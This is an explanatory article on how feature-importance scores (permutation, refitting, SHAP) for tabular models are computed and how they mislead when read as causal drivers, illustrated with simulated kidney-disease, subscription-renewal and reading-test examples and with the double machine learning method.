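# How feature-importance scores from tabular models mislead decision-makers, and how domain experts check them

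## What a feature-importance score measures

A feature-importance score measures how much a model's predictions, or their accuracy, depend on one of its inputs. Analysts compute these scores mostly for models trained on tables of data, in fields such as credit scoring, medicine and equipment maintenance, and usually report them as a ranking. Managers, doctors and engineers often read the ranking as a list of things worth changing. Analysts can calculate the scores in several ways, which can rank the same inputs differently, and none measures how the outcome changes when someone changes an input.

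A bike-rental firm might want to forecast daily demand. One well-known public dataset of bike rentals has 731 rows, one per day, and 12 columns, including temperature, wind speed, season and day of the week. Each of these columns is a feature, the number of rentals is the outcome, and a model that predicts the outcome from a table like this is a tabular model. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on this dataset.

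An analyst judging such a model needs a loss, which is a penalty for each wrong prediction. The usual loss for numerical outcomes is squared error, so a forecast of 4,000 rentals on a day with 4,500 gets a penalty of 500², or 250,000. The analyst also needs held-out data, rows not used in training, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training rows. On held-out days the forest had a typical error of 623 rentals and an R² of 0.90, meaning it accounted for 90% of the variation in demand. The analyst needs held-out rows to compute importance scores for the same reason. Ewald and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which columns of pure noise appeared important when researchers scored them on the training data.

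### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model that can make predictions. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, sets out the procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*. In terms of loss it runs as follows:

1. Compute the model's mean loss on the held-out rows.
2. Shuffle one column across the rows, leaving the other columns and the outcome in place.
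3. Let the same model, without retraining, predict from the scrambled table, and compute the mean loss again.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times, average the losses, and subtract the loss from step 1.
5. Restore the column and go on to the next one.

For feature $j$, with $n$ held-out rows and $K$ shuffles, the score is

$$\text{PI}_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{(k,j)})\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

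where $L$ is the loss, $f$ the model, $y_i$ the outcome in row $i$, and $x_i^{(k,j)}$ that row's features after the $k$-th shuffle of column $j$.

Suppose, for example, that the outcome equals $3a + b$ plus noise, and the model has learned exactly $3a + b$. The inputs $a$ and $b$ are independent and each has variance 1. Shuffling $a$ gives each row another row's value, $a'$, which changes the prediction by $3(a' - a)$. The noise averages out of the difference between the loss before and after the shuffle, leaving the mean of $9(a' - a)^2$. The squared difference between two independent draws with variance 1 averages 2, so $a$ scores 18. By the same steps, $b$ scores 2. In general, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the score is twice the squared coefficient times the variance of the feature (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, *Please Stop Permuting Features*).

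Feature $a$ has three times the coefficient of $b$ but nine times the score, because the loss squares the prediction errors. The score also depends on variance, so a feature that hardly varies in the data scores near zero even if its coefficient is large.

### Refitting importance

Another way to test a feature is to delete its column and train the model again. Refitting importance, also known as LOCO ("leave one covariate out"), is the rise in held-out loss that results:

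$$\text{RI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_{-j}(x_{i,-j})\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$, and $x_{i,-j}$ is the row without that feature. In the small case, the best prediction a model trained without $a$ can make is $b$ plus the average of $3a$. Its squared error rises by 9, the variance of $3a$. Without $b$, the error rises by 1.

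These retraining scores are half the permutation scores, and Hooker and Mentch's results imply the same factor for any linear model with independent inputs. Shuffling replaces a feature's correct value with one from another row, so the variance of both values adds to the error. A model retrained without the feature in effect uses the feature's average, so only the variance of the correct value adds to the error.

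Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. But when features are correlated, the two scores can rank them differently, because a retrained model can recover some of the deleted column's information from the remaining columns. When Ewald and colleagues computed both scores for the bike-rental forest, temperature and season were in the top six under both, but the order changed.

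Tree models also have a built-in score that adds up how much each feature's splits improved the fit during training. The scikit-learn documentation warns that this score strongly favours features with many distinct values over those with few, such as yes/no columns.

### Shapley values and global SHAP importance

Permutation and refitting importance give one number per feature for a whole dataset. A Shapley value belongs to a single prediction. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. In machine learning the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the gap between one row's prediction and the average prediction. Start from the average, reveal the row's features one at a time, and note how far the prediction moves when the turn of feature $j$ comes. That move can depend on which features are already known, so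 the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, write it as

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is a set that comes before $j$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ precede $j$.

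Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the gap that satisfies four properties. The shares add up to the whole gap, features that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero. The fourth property is that a feature's share in the sum of two games equals the sum of its shares in each game.

In the small case, let $a$ and $b$ both average 0 and take a row with $a = 2$ and $b = -1$. The prediction is 5 and the average prediction is 0. Revealing $a$ moves the prediction by 6 and revealing $b$ moves it by −1, whichever comes first, so the Shapley values are 6 and −1. The order matters when features interact. When features are correlated, the values used to fill in the still-hidden features also matter. The most common software packages, including SHAP, take these values from other rows, as Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026)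 note in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*.

To get a ranking out of these row-by-row values, analysts average their absolute size over the rows:

$$\text{global SHAP importance}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_j(x_i)|$$

Without the absolute value, the positive and negative contributions would cancel. If $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed, the result is about 2.4 for $a$ and 0.8 for $b$, a ratio of three to one, compared with nine to one for permutation importance. Both methods rank $a$ first, but $b$ looks negligible on a bar chart of the permutation scores and fairly substantial on a SHAP chart of the same model.

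Ewald and colleagues point out a less visible difference, which is that the SHAP formula uses only the model's predictions and not the outcome. Suppose a badly overfitted model depends on a column of random numbers. Its predictions change with that column, so the column gets a fairly high global SHAP importance. Permutation importance on held-out rows would not give it a high score, because the column doesn't help the model predict the outcome in those rows.

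### What the scores cost to compute

For a long time, computing time strongly influenced which score people used. Permutation importance requires only predictions, which a trained forest makes with very little computation. Refitting importance requires training a new model for every feature. Exact Shapley values require $v(S)$ for each of the $2^M$ sets of features. That is 4,096 sets for the 12 bike-rental features and over a million for 20 features, so most software uses a sample of the sets.

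Tabular foundation models reduce the computation needed for retraining. Such a model is pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, then takes a new training table as context and predicts further rows in one pass. Retraining without a column now means running the same model on a narrower table. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) used this to make refitting importance and retraining-based Shapley values practical for TabPFN, one such model, when it could take only about a thousand training rows. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (May 2026), a report on a later model in the same family, tabular foundation models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks.

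The catch is that prediction has become the expensive step. Mindful Modeler's *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* gives timings for TabICL, a rival of TabPFN. Permutation importance on a table of 1,000 rows took 104 seconds on a laptop, far longer than a random forest would need. Refitting importance took TabICL about as long as permutation importance, whereas for the forest it took ten times as long. (The forest was still much cheaper in total.)

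Shapley values need the most predictions, but TabPFN-3 can calculate them more than 120 times faster on large tables by storing what it has computed from the training table and reusing it at every call. Prior Labs reports 1.08 seconds per explained row with 200,000 training rows and 500 features. At that rate, a global SHAP importance averaged over 1,000 rows takes 18 minutes. This reuse works only while the training table stays fixed, so it suits methods that fill in hidden features but not the approach in shapiq's *Explaining TabPFN*, which drops the hidden columns and refits the model.

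*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents ShapPFN, a small model that produces Shapley values in the same pass as its predictions. It matched the accuracy of an otherwise identical model without that ability, though the larger TabPFN v2 was more accurate than both. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN to estimate $v(S)$ when explaining other kinds of models. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer permutation importance for tables of moderate size.

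### Reading a ranking

scikit-learn's documentation works through an example with data on diabetes patients, in which the outcome is how far the disease had progressed a year later. The model is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Its R² on held-out patients is 0.356. After 30 shuffles of each column, the ranking is:

| Feature | Mean drop in R² | Spread over shuffles |
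|---|---|---|
| s5 (a blood measurement) | 0.204 | ±0.050 |
| bmi (body mass index) | 0.176 | ±0.048 |
| bp (blood pressure) | 0.088 | ±0.033 |
| sex | 0.056 | ±0.023 |

A higher R² is better, so the score here is a fall in R² instead of a rise in loss. The top line means that scrambling s5 lowers the model's R² from 0.356 to about 0.152. The example leaves out the other six features because it prints only those whose mean importance is more than twice the spread.

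The scores add up to 0.524, well above the model's accuracy of 0.356, so they are not shares of that accuracy. In the small case the scores added up to 20, although $a$ and $b$ together account for a variance of only 10. The score for s5 is only 0.028 higher than the score for bmi, and each has a spread of about 0.05, so the two could easily change places in any single shuffle. The spread covers only variation between shuffles, for one fitted model and one set of held-out patients.

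The ranking can also depend on the choice of loss. Squared error gives the same order as R², because each squared-error score is the R² score multiplied by the variance of the outcome. With percentage error, sex drops off the list. Model quality probably matters more here. According to scikit-learn's documentation, a feature that scores low in a poor model may be very important in a good one. An R² of 0.356 leaves almost two thirds of the variation unexplained, and the ranking doesn't show which features a better model would use to explain the rest.

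### Three questions behind one ranking

Someone looking at the diabetes ranking may want to know any of the following:

- What does this model rely on?
- Which features carry information about the outcome?
- What would change the outcome if someone acted on it?

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature, and global SHAP importance measures how much the feature contributes to the model's predictions. Both show how much the model relies on the feature, so either can help an engineer who suspects that a model relies on a faulty sensor.

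Refitting importance comes closer to measuring information, but only in a narrow sense. Ewald and colleagues show that if the full and reduced models are both as good as possible, a nonzero score means the feature is still associated with the outcome once all the other features are known. An informative feature can still score zero. If a table holds the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, deleting either column does not make the predictions worse. To measure how informative a feature is by itself, an analyst can train a model on that feature alone and compare it with a constant prediction.

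Ewald and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who has several biomarkers for a disease. Some biomarkers may be associated with the disease, yet the clinic may not have to measure them all. A feature can also be needed even though it has no association with the outcome on its own. When two switches control a hall light, the position of one gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. Permutation importance can indicate either kind of information only under assumptions about how the features depend on one another, which Ewald and colleagues call typically unrealistic.

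No feature-importance score can show by itself whether changing a feature would change the outcome. Each score is calculated from a table and a model, and neither records how the outcome came about. Suppose one table lists the severity of a symptom next to the severity of the disease that causes it, and another lists the dose of a toxin next to the severity of the illness it causes. If the two tables contained the same numbers, every score would be the same, but lowering the values in the first column would make the illness less severe only for the poisoned patients. Ewald and colleagues note that treating the symptoms does not affect the disease, and that learning the effect of an intervention takes experiments or causal knowledge from outside the table. Sarpong and Commey (2026) likewise argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution scores become causal only under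 assumptions that researchers rarely state and that are true even less often.

A feature can also score zero even though changing it would affect the outcome. If the bike-rental firm charged the same price every day, a price column would score zero on every measure, even though a higher price would very likely reduce rentals.

Even specialists describe importance scores in causal terms. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that marketers could use the scores to explain to stakeholders which customer characteristics "drive engagement with advertisements", which implies causation. The 0.176 for body mass index in the diabetes ranking is easy to misread in the same way. That score is equally compatible with weight loss slowing the disease and with weight loss making no difference to it.

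## Features that predict an outcome without driving it

To judge whether weight loss would slow diabetes, a doctor needs to know which variables affect which, and the table of patient data doesn't record that. Researchers often draw these effects in a causal diagram, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects.

### Drivers, mediators and confounders

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, worked through such a diagram with simulated hospital patients, some of whom have kidney disease. They wrote the simulation, so they knew every arrow. One path runs from smoking to high blood pressure, and from high blood pressure to kidney disease. Diabetes has an arrow to kidney disease and another to insulin, because doctors prescribe insulin for diabetes. No arrow runs from insulin to kidney disease. The main causal terms are easy to define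 with this example:

- A driver is a feature that would change the outcome if someone changed it. Smoking and high blood pressure are both drivers of kidney disease.
- A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. High blood pressure is the mediator between smoking and kidney disease.
- A confounder is a variable that affects both a feature and the outcome. Diabetes is a confounder of insulin and kidney disease.
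- A spurious correlate is a feature associated with the outcome although changing it would not change the outcome. Insulin is one here.
- A proxy is a feature that carries information about a driver without being one. Insulin is a proxy for diabetes.

An indirect cause is still a cause. In this simulation, smoking affects the kidneys only by raising blood pressure, but if fewer people smoked, fewer would get kidney disease. A feature with a confounder may have no effect at all, like insulin, or it may have a real effect that the confounder exaggerates, hides or reverses.

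A feature can predict an outcome well without affecting it. In an invented example, 20% of patients have diabetes, and doctors have prescribed insulin to half of them and to nobody else. Kidney disease affects 30% of patients with diabetes and 10% of the others, whether or not they take insulin. Then 30% of insulin users have kidney disease, compared with about 12% of everyone else. But if a hospital gave insulin to every patient, or to none, 14% would have kidney disease.

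In the usual notation, $E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average outcome among cases where the feature happens to equal $x$. A predictive model estimates this kind of average. $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the average outcome if someone set the feature to $x$ in every case and let its effects follow. The feature is a driver if $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ changes with $x$. When $Z$ is the only confounder,

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x, z]\,P(z \mid x)$$

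$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid x, z]\,P(z)$$

The formulas differ only in the weights. Every insulin user has diabetes, so $P(z \mid x)$ puts all the weight on the 30% risk. Only 20% of the whole population has diabetes, so weighting by $P(z)$ gives 14%.

Carriero and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 simulated patients with XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They gave it smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin, but not diabetes. The model predicted fairly well. Given one new patient with kidney disease and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the right one 80% of the time. Yet smoking came last of the four features in the SHAP ranking, and insulin had the strongest association with the outcome. (Age appeared to lower the risk, although it raises it in the simulation, because the data covered only patients in hospital.)

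Smoking came last because it adds little to a prediction that already uses blood pressure. Insulin scored high because diabetes was missing from the table, and Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would probably lose its importance if diabetes were included. Adding a column can therefore lower the rank of a real cause as well as that of a spurious correlate. A hospital that treated the ranking as a list of things to change might neglect smoking and cut back on insulin. Cutting back on insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably harm patients.

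### The subscription example

In a well-known business example, all three features at the top of the ranking are misleading. It comes from the documentation of the SHAP software, in an article whose authors include SHAP's developer, Scott Lundberg. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers of a company that wants to predict who will renew a subscription. The table has eight features:

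- the discount the company offered
- how much it spent on advertising to the customer
- the customer's monthly usage
- the time since the last product upgrade
- the number of bugs the customer reported
- the number of interactions with the customer
- the number of sales calls
- the state of the regional economy

Renewal also depends on how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs they ran into, reported or not, but neither variable is in the table.

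Dillon and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on the eight features. Discount, ad spend and bugs reported came out as the top three by global SHAP importance. Because the data came from a simulation, they could change one feature at a time, rerun it, and compare the true effect with the pattern in the SHAP values:

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Small increase | Decrease |
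| Ad spend | None | Increase |
| Bugs reported | None | Increase |
| Economy | Increase | Increase of about the right size |
| Sales calls | Increase | Increase, but too small |

The number of bugs a customer reports is spuriously correlated with renewal. Customers who use the product a lot run into more bugs, and customers who need it are more likely to report them and much more likely to renew. Running into a bug makes renewal slightly less likely, but needing the product has a far larger effect, so customers who report bugs renew more often than those who don't.

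Larger discounts do make renewal more likely, but the SHAP values give their effect the wrong sign. The company's sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, and many of those customers leave anyway. In the simulation's published code, customers whose product need is about one standard deviation above the average get a 19% discount on average, while those the same distance below get 31%. The lower need reduces the log-odds of renewal by 2.52, whereas the extra discount raises them by only 0.04. For a customer with an even chance of renewing, the first change would lower that chance to about 7%, and the second would raise it to 51%. A model without product need therefore learns mainly that customers with large discounts tend to leave.

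Ad spend has no effect on renewal in the simulation, and this time the table includes the confounders. The company spends more on advertising to customers who use the product heavily or upgraded recently. Heavy use and recent upgrades both make renewal more likely, so ad spend carries information about two real drivers.

XGBoost could have split on the two drivers, usage and upgrades, directly. But its regularisation favours simpler models when they predict about as well, and ad spend makes a simpler model possible because it summarises both drivers in one column. The settings in this example probably strengthened that preference, because each tree could make only two splits in a row, and a single split on ad spend captures some of the information in both drivers.

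The model is still useful if the company only wants a forecast. Customers who report more bugs do renew more often, so a finance team that uses the feature will estimate next year's revenue more accurately. But the SHAP values can mislead another team that uses the same model to decide how to keep more customers. If that team treated the values as advice, it would ask engineers to add bugs and sales staff to withdraw discounts. Most people would question adding bugs, but advertising more sounds sensible, so the company might discover that mistake only after spending the money.

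The model estimates the economy's effect correctly because, in this simulation, the economy varies independently of everything else that affects renewal. Here $P(z \mid x)$ equals $P(z)$, so the two formulas above give the same answer. Dillon and colleagues could partly check this with a chart that groups features carrying the same information about renewal, in which the economy stood apart from the other seven features. But such a chart can't reveal a confounder that is missing from the table. To find one, an analyst needs someone who knows the business. In this case, colleagues on the business side explained the discounts and the bug reports.

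The model understates the real effect of sales calls, for the same reason that smoking came last in the kidney example. According to the coefficients in the code, each call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, 0.105 through further interactions with the customer, and 0.126 by making the customer feel a greater need for the product. Most of the calls' apparent effect shows up in the interactions column instead. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect.

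### Double machine learning

Analysts can sometimes correct a mistake like the one about ad spend with the data they already have. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, a method for estimating the effect of one feature when the table includes its confounders. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from its possible confounders, which can be any features that ad spend does not itself affect.
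2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and test whether what is left of ad spend predicts what is left of renewal.

To see why this works, let $T$ be the feature of interest and $W$ the possible confounders, and suppose the outcome is

$$Y = \theta T + g(W) + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the effect of $T$, $g$ can be any function, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Averaging over cases with the same $W$ gives $E[Y \mid W] = \theta E[T \mid W] + g(W)$. Subtracting this from the line above removes $g(W)$:

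$$Y - E[Y \mid W] = \theta\,\big(T - E[T \mid W]\big) + \varepsilon$$

An ordinary regression of the left-hand side on the bracketed term then estimates $\theta$. In practice, each row's predictions come from models trained on other rows, so that overfitting doesn't distort the residuals.

The method gave a P value of 0.85 for ad spend. If advertising had no effect, about 85% of repeated samples would give an estimate at least this far from zero, so the analysis found no evidence that advertising affects renewal. That is correct for this simulation, but a high P value cannot prove that an effect is zero. Once usage and the last upgrade are held fixed, ad spend varies only by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, so even a real effect might be hard to detect.

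Double machine learning also depends on which features the analyst controls for. If the analyst wants the full effect of sales calls but controls for interactions, the estimate leaves out the part of the effect that passes through interactions. The analyst should drop interactions from the controls, but needs a causal diagram to see this.

Dillon and colleagues consider it safer to control for a feature when in doubt, because an unnecessary control tends to hide a real effect, while a missing one tends to create a false effect. This is reasonable advice for mediators, but controlling for a collider, a variable that two others affect, can also create a false effect.

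A missing confounder is a much harder problem. Dillon and colleagues applied the method to discounts, controlling for all seven other features, and still got a large negative effect. If $U$ is a confounder missing from the table and $\gamma$ is its effect on the outcome, the term $\gamma\,(U - E[U \mid W])$ stays in the equation. For discounts, $U$ is product need. Customers with more need than their other features suggest tend to get smaller discounts and to renew more often, which biases the estimated effect of discounts downward. Data on more customers would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

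The company could measure product need, perhaps with a survey, or it could offer discounts at random. Where neither is possible, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for something that comes close to randomisation:

- The company might send a random group of customers an email encouraging them to try a new feature, and use that nudge to estimate the feature's effect.
- If it introduces a change at different times for different customers, it can compare how their renewal rates move.
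- If customers qualify for a benefit only above a cut-off, such as $5,000 of revenue a month, it can compare those just above with those just below.

All of these methods estimate the effect of one feature at a time. Carriero and colleagues point out that the assumptions behind a causal estimate usually hold for at most one variable in a model. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect. The name refers to the table where papers tend to print the coefficients. Reading a whole importance ranking causally repeats the error, even if someone has justified a causal reading of one feature in it.

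### How often researchers read importance as cause

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or of LIME, a program that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. SHAP appeared in 94% of the papers. Human coders classified each paper with the help of a language model, and the team settled any disagreements.

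Wang and colleagues found that in 42.5% of the papers, researchers used the scores as evidence about the real outcome, not just the model's predictions. The share was 16.1% in leading journals (nine of 56 papers), which implies about 54% in the others. One paper used SHAP to find out which smartphone features customers prefer. Another presented high-scoring features as drivers of hotel guests' satisfaction and based advice to managers on them. Wang and colleagues also counted claims that a feature is associated with the outcome, which may not be causal claims, so the 42.5% isn't exactly a rate of causal misreading.

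The scores may still point to the right features most of the time. Wang and colleagues tested this on 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 rows each, varying the number of features, the correlation between them and the complexity of the true formula. For each dataset, they picked the best of many models and compared its SHAP ranking with the ranking from the true formula. The agreement was high on average. But in the worst datasets, mainly because of correlated features, the rank correlation fell to about 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

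The defender is therefore right about the typical case, at least under these conditions. But the outcome depended only on noise and on features the model had, so no dataset was missing a confounder like product need. Real tables often lack important variables, which could make the errors considerably larger.

Medical researchers have made similar mistakes with ordinary regression models. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* (Romo, Barcellini and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 studies of treatment outcomes in people with drug-resistant tuberculosis. Two reviewers judged whether each study's research question, statistics, results and discussion concerned prediction or causes, and found that 32 studies (80%) mixed the two. In 27 studies, researchers had chosen variables for their ability to predict the outcome, but only two studies discussed the results purely as predictions.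 Among 30 studies with a predictive question or method, 15 described predictors as causes and 19 proposed interventions to change them.

Those figures come from a small sample in a narrow field, and a study counted as mixed if any one of its parts was. *Prediction or causality*, a 2021 review of top journals in six medical fields, gives a lower rate of 26%, or 46 of 180 studies. Neither review is specifically about importance scores. The habit is also common outside medicine. According to Silicon Canals, a news site, Calvin Isch and colleagues found causal language in the title or abstract of 46.3% of 194,631 social science articles based on data from a single point in time. By 2024 the share was above 60%.

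Reading estimates from predictive studies as causal effects can do harm. Romo and colleagues cite the belief, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that smoking protects people from infection. This belief arose partly from that mistake. It led to fruitless research on nicotine and may have increased tobacco use.

### Do recommendations respect the caveat?

Many authors now warn readers that SHAP values are not causal, but warnings don't always change what people do. Practitioners often overlook textbook caveats about correlated features, according to *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog. Avoiding causal language doesn't always stop researchers from treating predictors as causes either. Of the 19 tuberculosis studies that proposed changing a predictor, five never described predictors as causes.

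A better test is to look at what the authors recommend. A good prediction is enough to decide which patients to monitor closely, or to tell a couple their chances of having a child. But recommending that someone change a feature to change the outcome requires evidence that the feature drives the outcome.

A recent fertility study largely passes this test. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted live births from 7,773 egg-retrieval cycles at one hospital in China. The woman's age and embryo quality had the highest global SHAP importance. Fu and colleagues warn that changing a high-scoring feature might not change the chance of a birth, and they mostly confine their advice to counselling patients and deciding which data to collect. The embryo score would be hard to act on anyway, because it combines the number of embryos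 transferred with how many were high quality.

Other papers are less consistent. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (2026) concerns patients taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It clearly warns that the top predictors may mark severe disease rather than determine how well the treatment works, but a few sentences later it suggests that the models may help guide earlier monitoring or "therapeutic optimization". The paper calls for validation on new patients first, which would test the predictions but not necessarily the effect of changing treatment.

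*Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (2026), a study of brain haemorrhage, states that SHAP does not infer causality, but it does so under the heading "SHAP and causal inference analysis". A reader who skims the headings would think that SHAP does infer causality.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (Han, 2026) is a more useful test because it is about where to direct public money. Han predicted how far home-internet subscriptions fall short of the national median in 83,359 small areas of the United States. The top four features all involved income or education. Han states repeatedly that SHAP values show predictive associations, not causes, then groups the areas by their SHAP values and matches the groups to policies.

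Han writes that subsidies and digital-skills training "may warrant investigation" in 21,116 poorer and mostly urban areas, and asks for pilot programmes to test whether such measures suit the areas. This caution is justified because income could score high not only if people can't afford a subscription, but also if poorer areas have more people who lack digital skills or see no use for the internet. A subsidy would mainly help with the cost, and a pilot could show whether cost is the main obstacle.

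The advice for 12,826 mostly rural areas is harder to defend. Han acknowledges that rurality is a proxy for several things, including terrain, infrastructure costs and competition between providers, and that the analysis cannot separate them. The table contains no data on where broadband is available, yet Han describes the infrastructure focus of a $42.45 billion federal programme as "well-suited to these areas". Han may be right, but the SHAP values aren't evidence for this, because they would be the same if the cables were already there and people found the service too expensive.

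## Why permutation importance inflates correlated features

Older children read better than younger ones and have bigger feet, so shoe size predicts reading ability without affecting it. Strobl, Hothorn and Zeileis (2009) used this example in *Party on!* to test importance scores. They simulated reading test results for 200 schoolchildren, with three features for each child: age, shoe size, and whether the child is a native speaker of the test language. Shoe size has no effect on the simulated results and correlates with them only because age, the confounder, affects both.

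Strobl and colleagues trained a random forest on these data and scored each feature by both permutation importance and conditional importance. Conditional importance shuffles a column only among rows with similar values for the other features, so a child can swap shoe sizes only with another child of about the same age.

| Feature | Permutation importance | Conditional importance |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 74.5 | 39.0 |
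| Shoe size | 18.3 | 1.5 |
| Native speaker | 12.6 | 10.9 |

Permutation importance ranks shoe size above native language, even though only native language affects reading. Conditional importance cuts shoe size's score by more than 90% and ranks it last, because shoe size carries no information about reading among children of the same age. Age also loses almost half its score. Children with the same shoe size tend to be close in age, so swapping ages among them changes the predictions less.

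The same pattern occurs in hospital records. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) recounts that hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, but that the correlation disappears among patients who were equally ill. Hospitals that take many serious cases have more of both.

In the kidney example, insulin scored high because diabetes was missing from the table. A missing feature can't explain the shoe-size result, because age was in the table and the forest could predict just as well without shoe size.

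### How a feature with no effect gains importance

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. One is that a tree splits on one feature at a time, choosing whichever best separates the rows at that point. Before the first split, nothing has accounted for age, so shoe size looks almost as useful as age. Random forests add to this because each split can use only a random selection of the features. In the reading forest, each split could choose from two of the three features, so age was unavailable about a third of the time and shoe size was the natural substitute.

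They showed this with twelve simulated features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. One of those four had no effect on the outcome, but when each split had several features to choose from, trees used it for their first split more often than they used features outside the correlated group that had strong effects. It lost most of this advantage further down the trees, where earlier splits had often already used the features that did affect the outcome.

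The other cause is that shuffling a feature to test its link with the outcome also breaks its links with the other features. If a random forest uses both age and shoe size, shuffling shoe size forces it to predict outcomes for six-year-olds with adult shoe sizes, and the resulting errors count towards the importance of shoe size.

A small invented case shows how much this can matter. Let the outcome equal $x_1$ plus noise, and let $x_2$ be a feature with no effect whose correlation with $x_1$ is $\rho$. Both average 0 and have variance 1. Suppose the model has learned a mixture, $f = (1-w)x_1 + w x_2$. Leaving out the noise, its error is $w(x_1 - x_2)$, which has a mean square of $2w^2(1-\rho)$. Shuffling $x_2$ replaces it with an unrelated value and raises the mean square to $2w^2$. The permutation importance of $x_2$ is the difference:

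$$\text{PI}_2 = 2w^2 - 2w^2(1-\rho) = 2w^2\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and $w = 0.3$, using $x_2$ adds only 0.018 to the squared error, so training penalizes it only weakly. The permutation importance of $x_2$ is 0.162, nine times that increase. Its conditional importance is exactly zero, because a value of $x_2$ taken from another row with the same $x_1$ fits as well as the original. For $x_1$, the permutation importance is 1.02 and the conditional importance is 0.27, so the real driver also loses much of its score under conditional importance, as age did.

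A feature with no effect can even score higher than the features that drive the outcome. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome equal to $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, together with three features that have no effect. The two drivers had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each useless feature had a correlation of 0.8 with both drivers. Under these settings, a useless feature has a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for a driver. The useless features got the highest scores on the forest's built-in importance measure. This measure differs from permutation importance, but both depend on which features the trees split on.

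### Predictions where there is no data

Shuffling a column can create impossible rows. If a medical table includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces rows for pregnant men. The model then has to extrapolate, which means predicting for rows unlike any in its training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) argues that this causes much of the error in permutation importance.

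They simulated ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, with known coefficients:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Hooker and colleagues trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 rows at a time. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the right order for all three kinds of model. They then gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.9 and kept the coefficients the same. The ranking didn't change for the linear models, but for the forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one.

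The linear models gave the right order because the formula for their permutation importance uses only a feature's coefficient and variance, not its correlation with other features. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. The comparison favours linear models because the true formula was linear, but it still shows that correlation distorts the ranking only when the model is also flexible enough to behave differently where it has no data.

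More data reduces the inflation but doesn't always remove it. In another version, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. As the tables grew, the inflation disappeared when the correlation was weak, but only shrank when it was strong.

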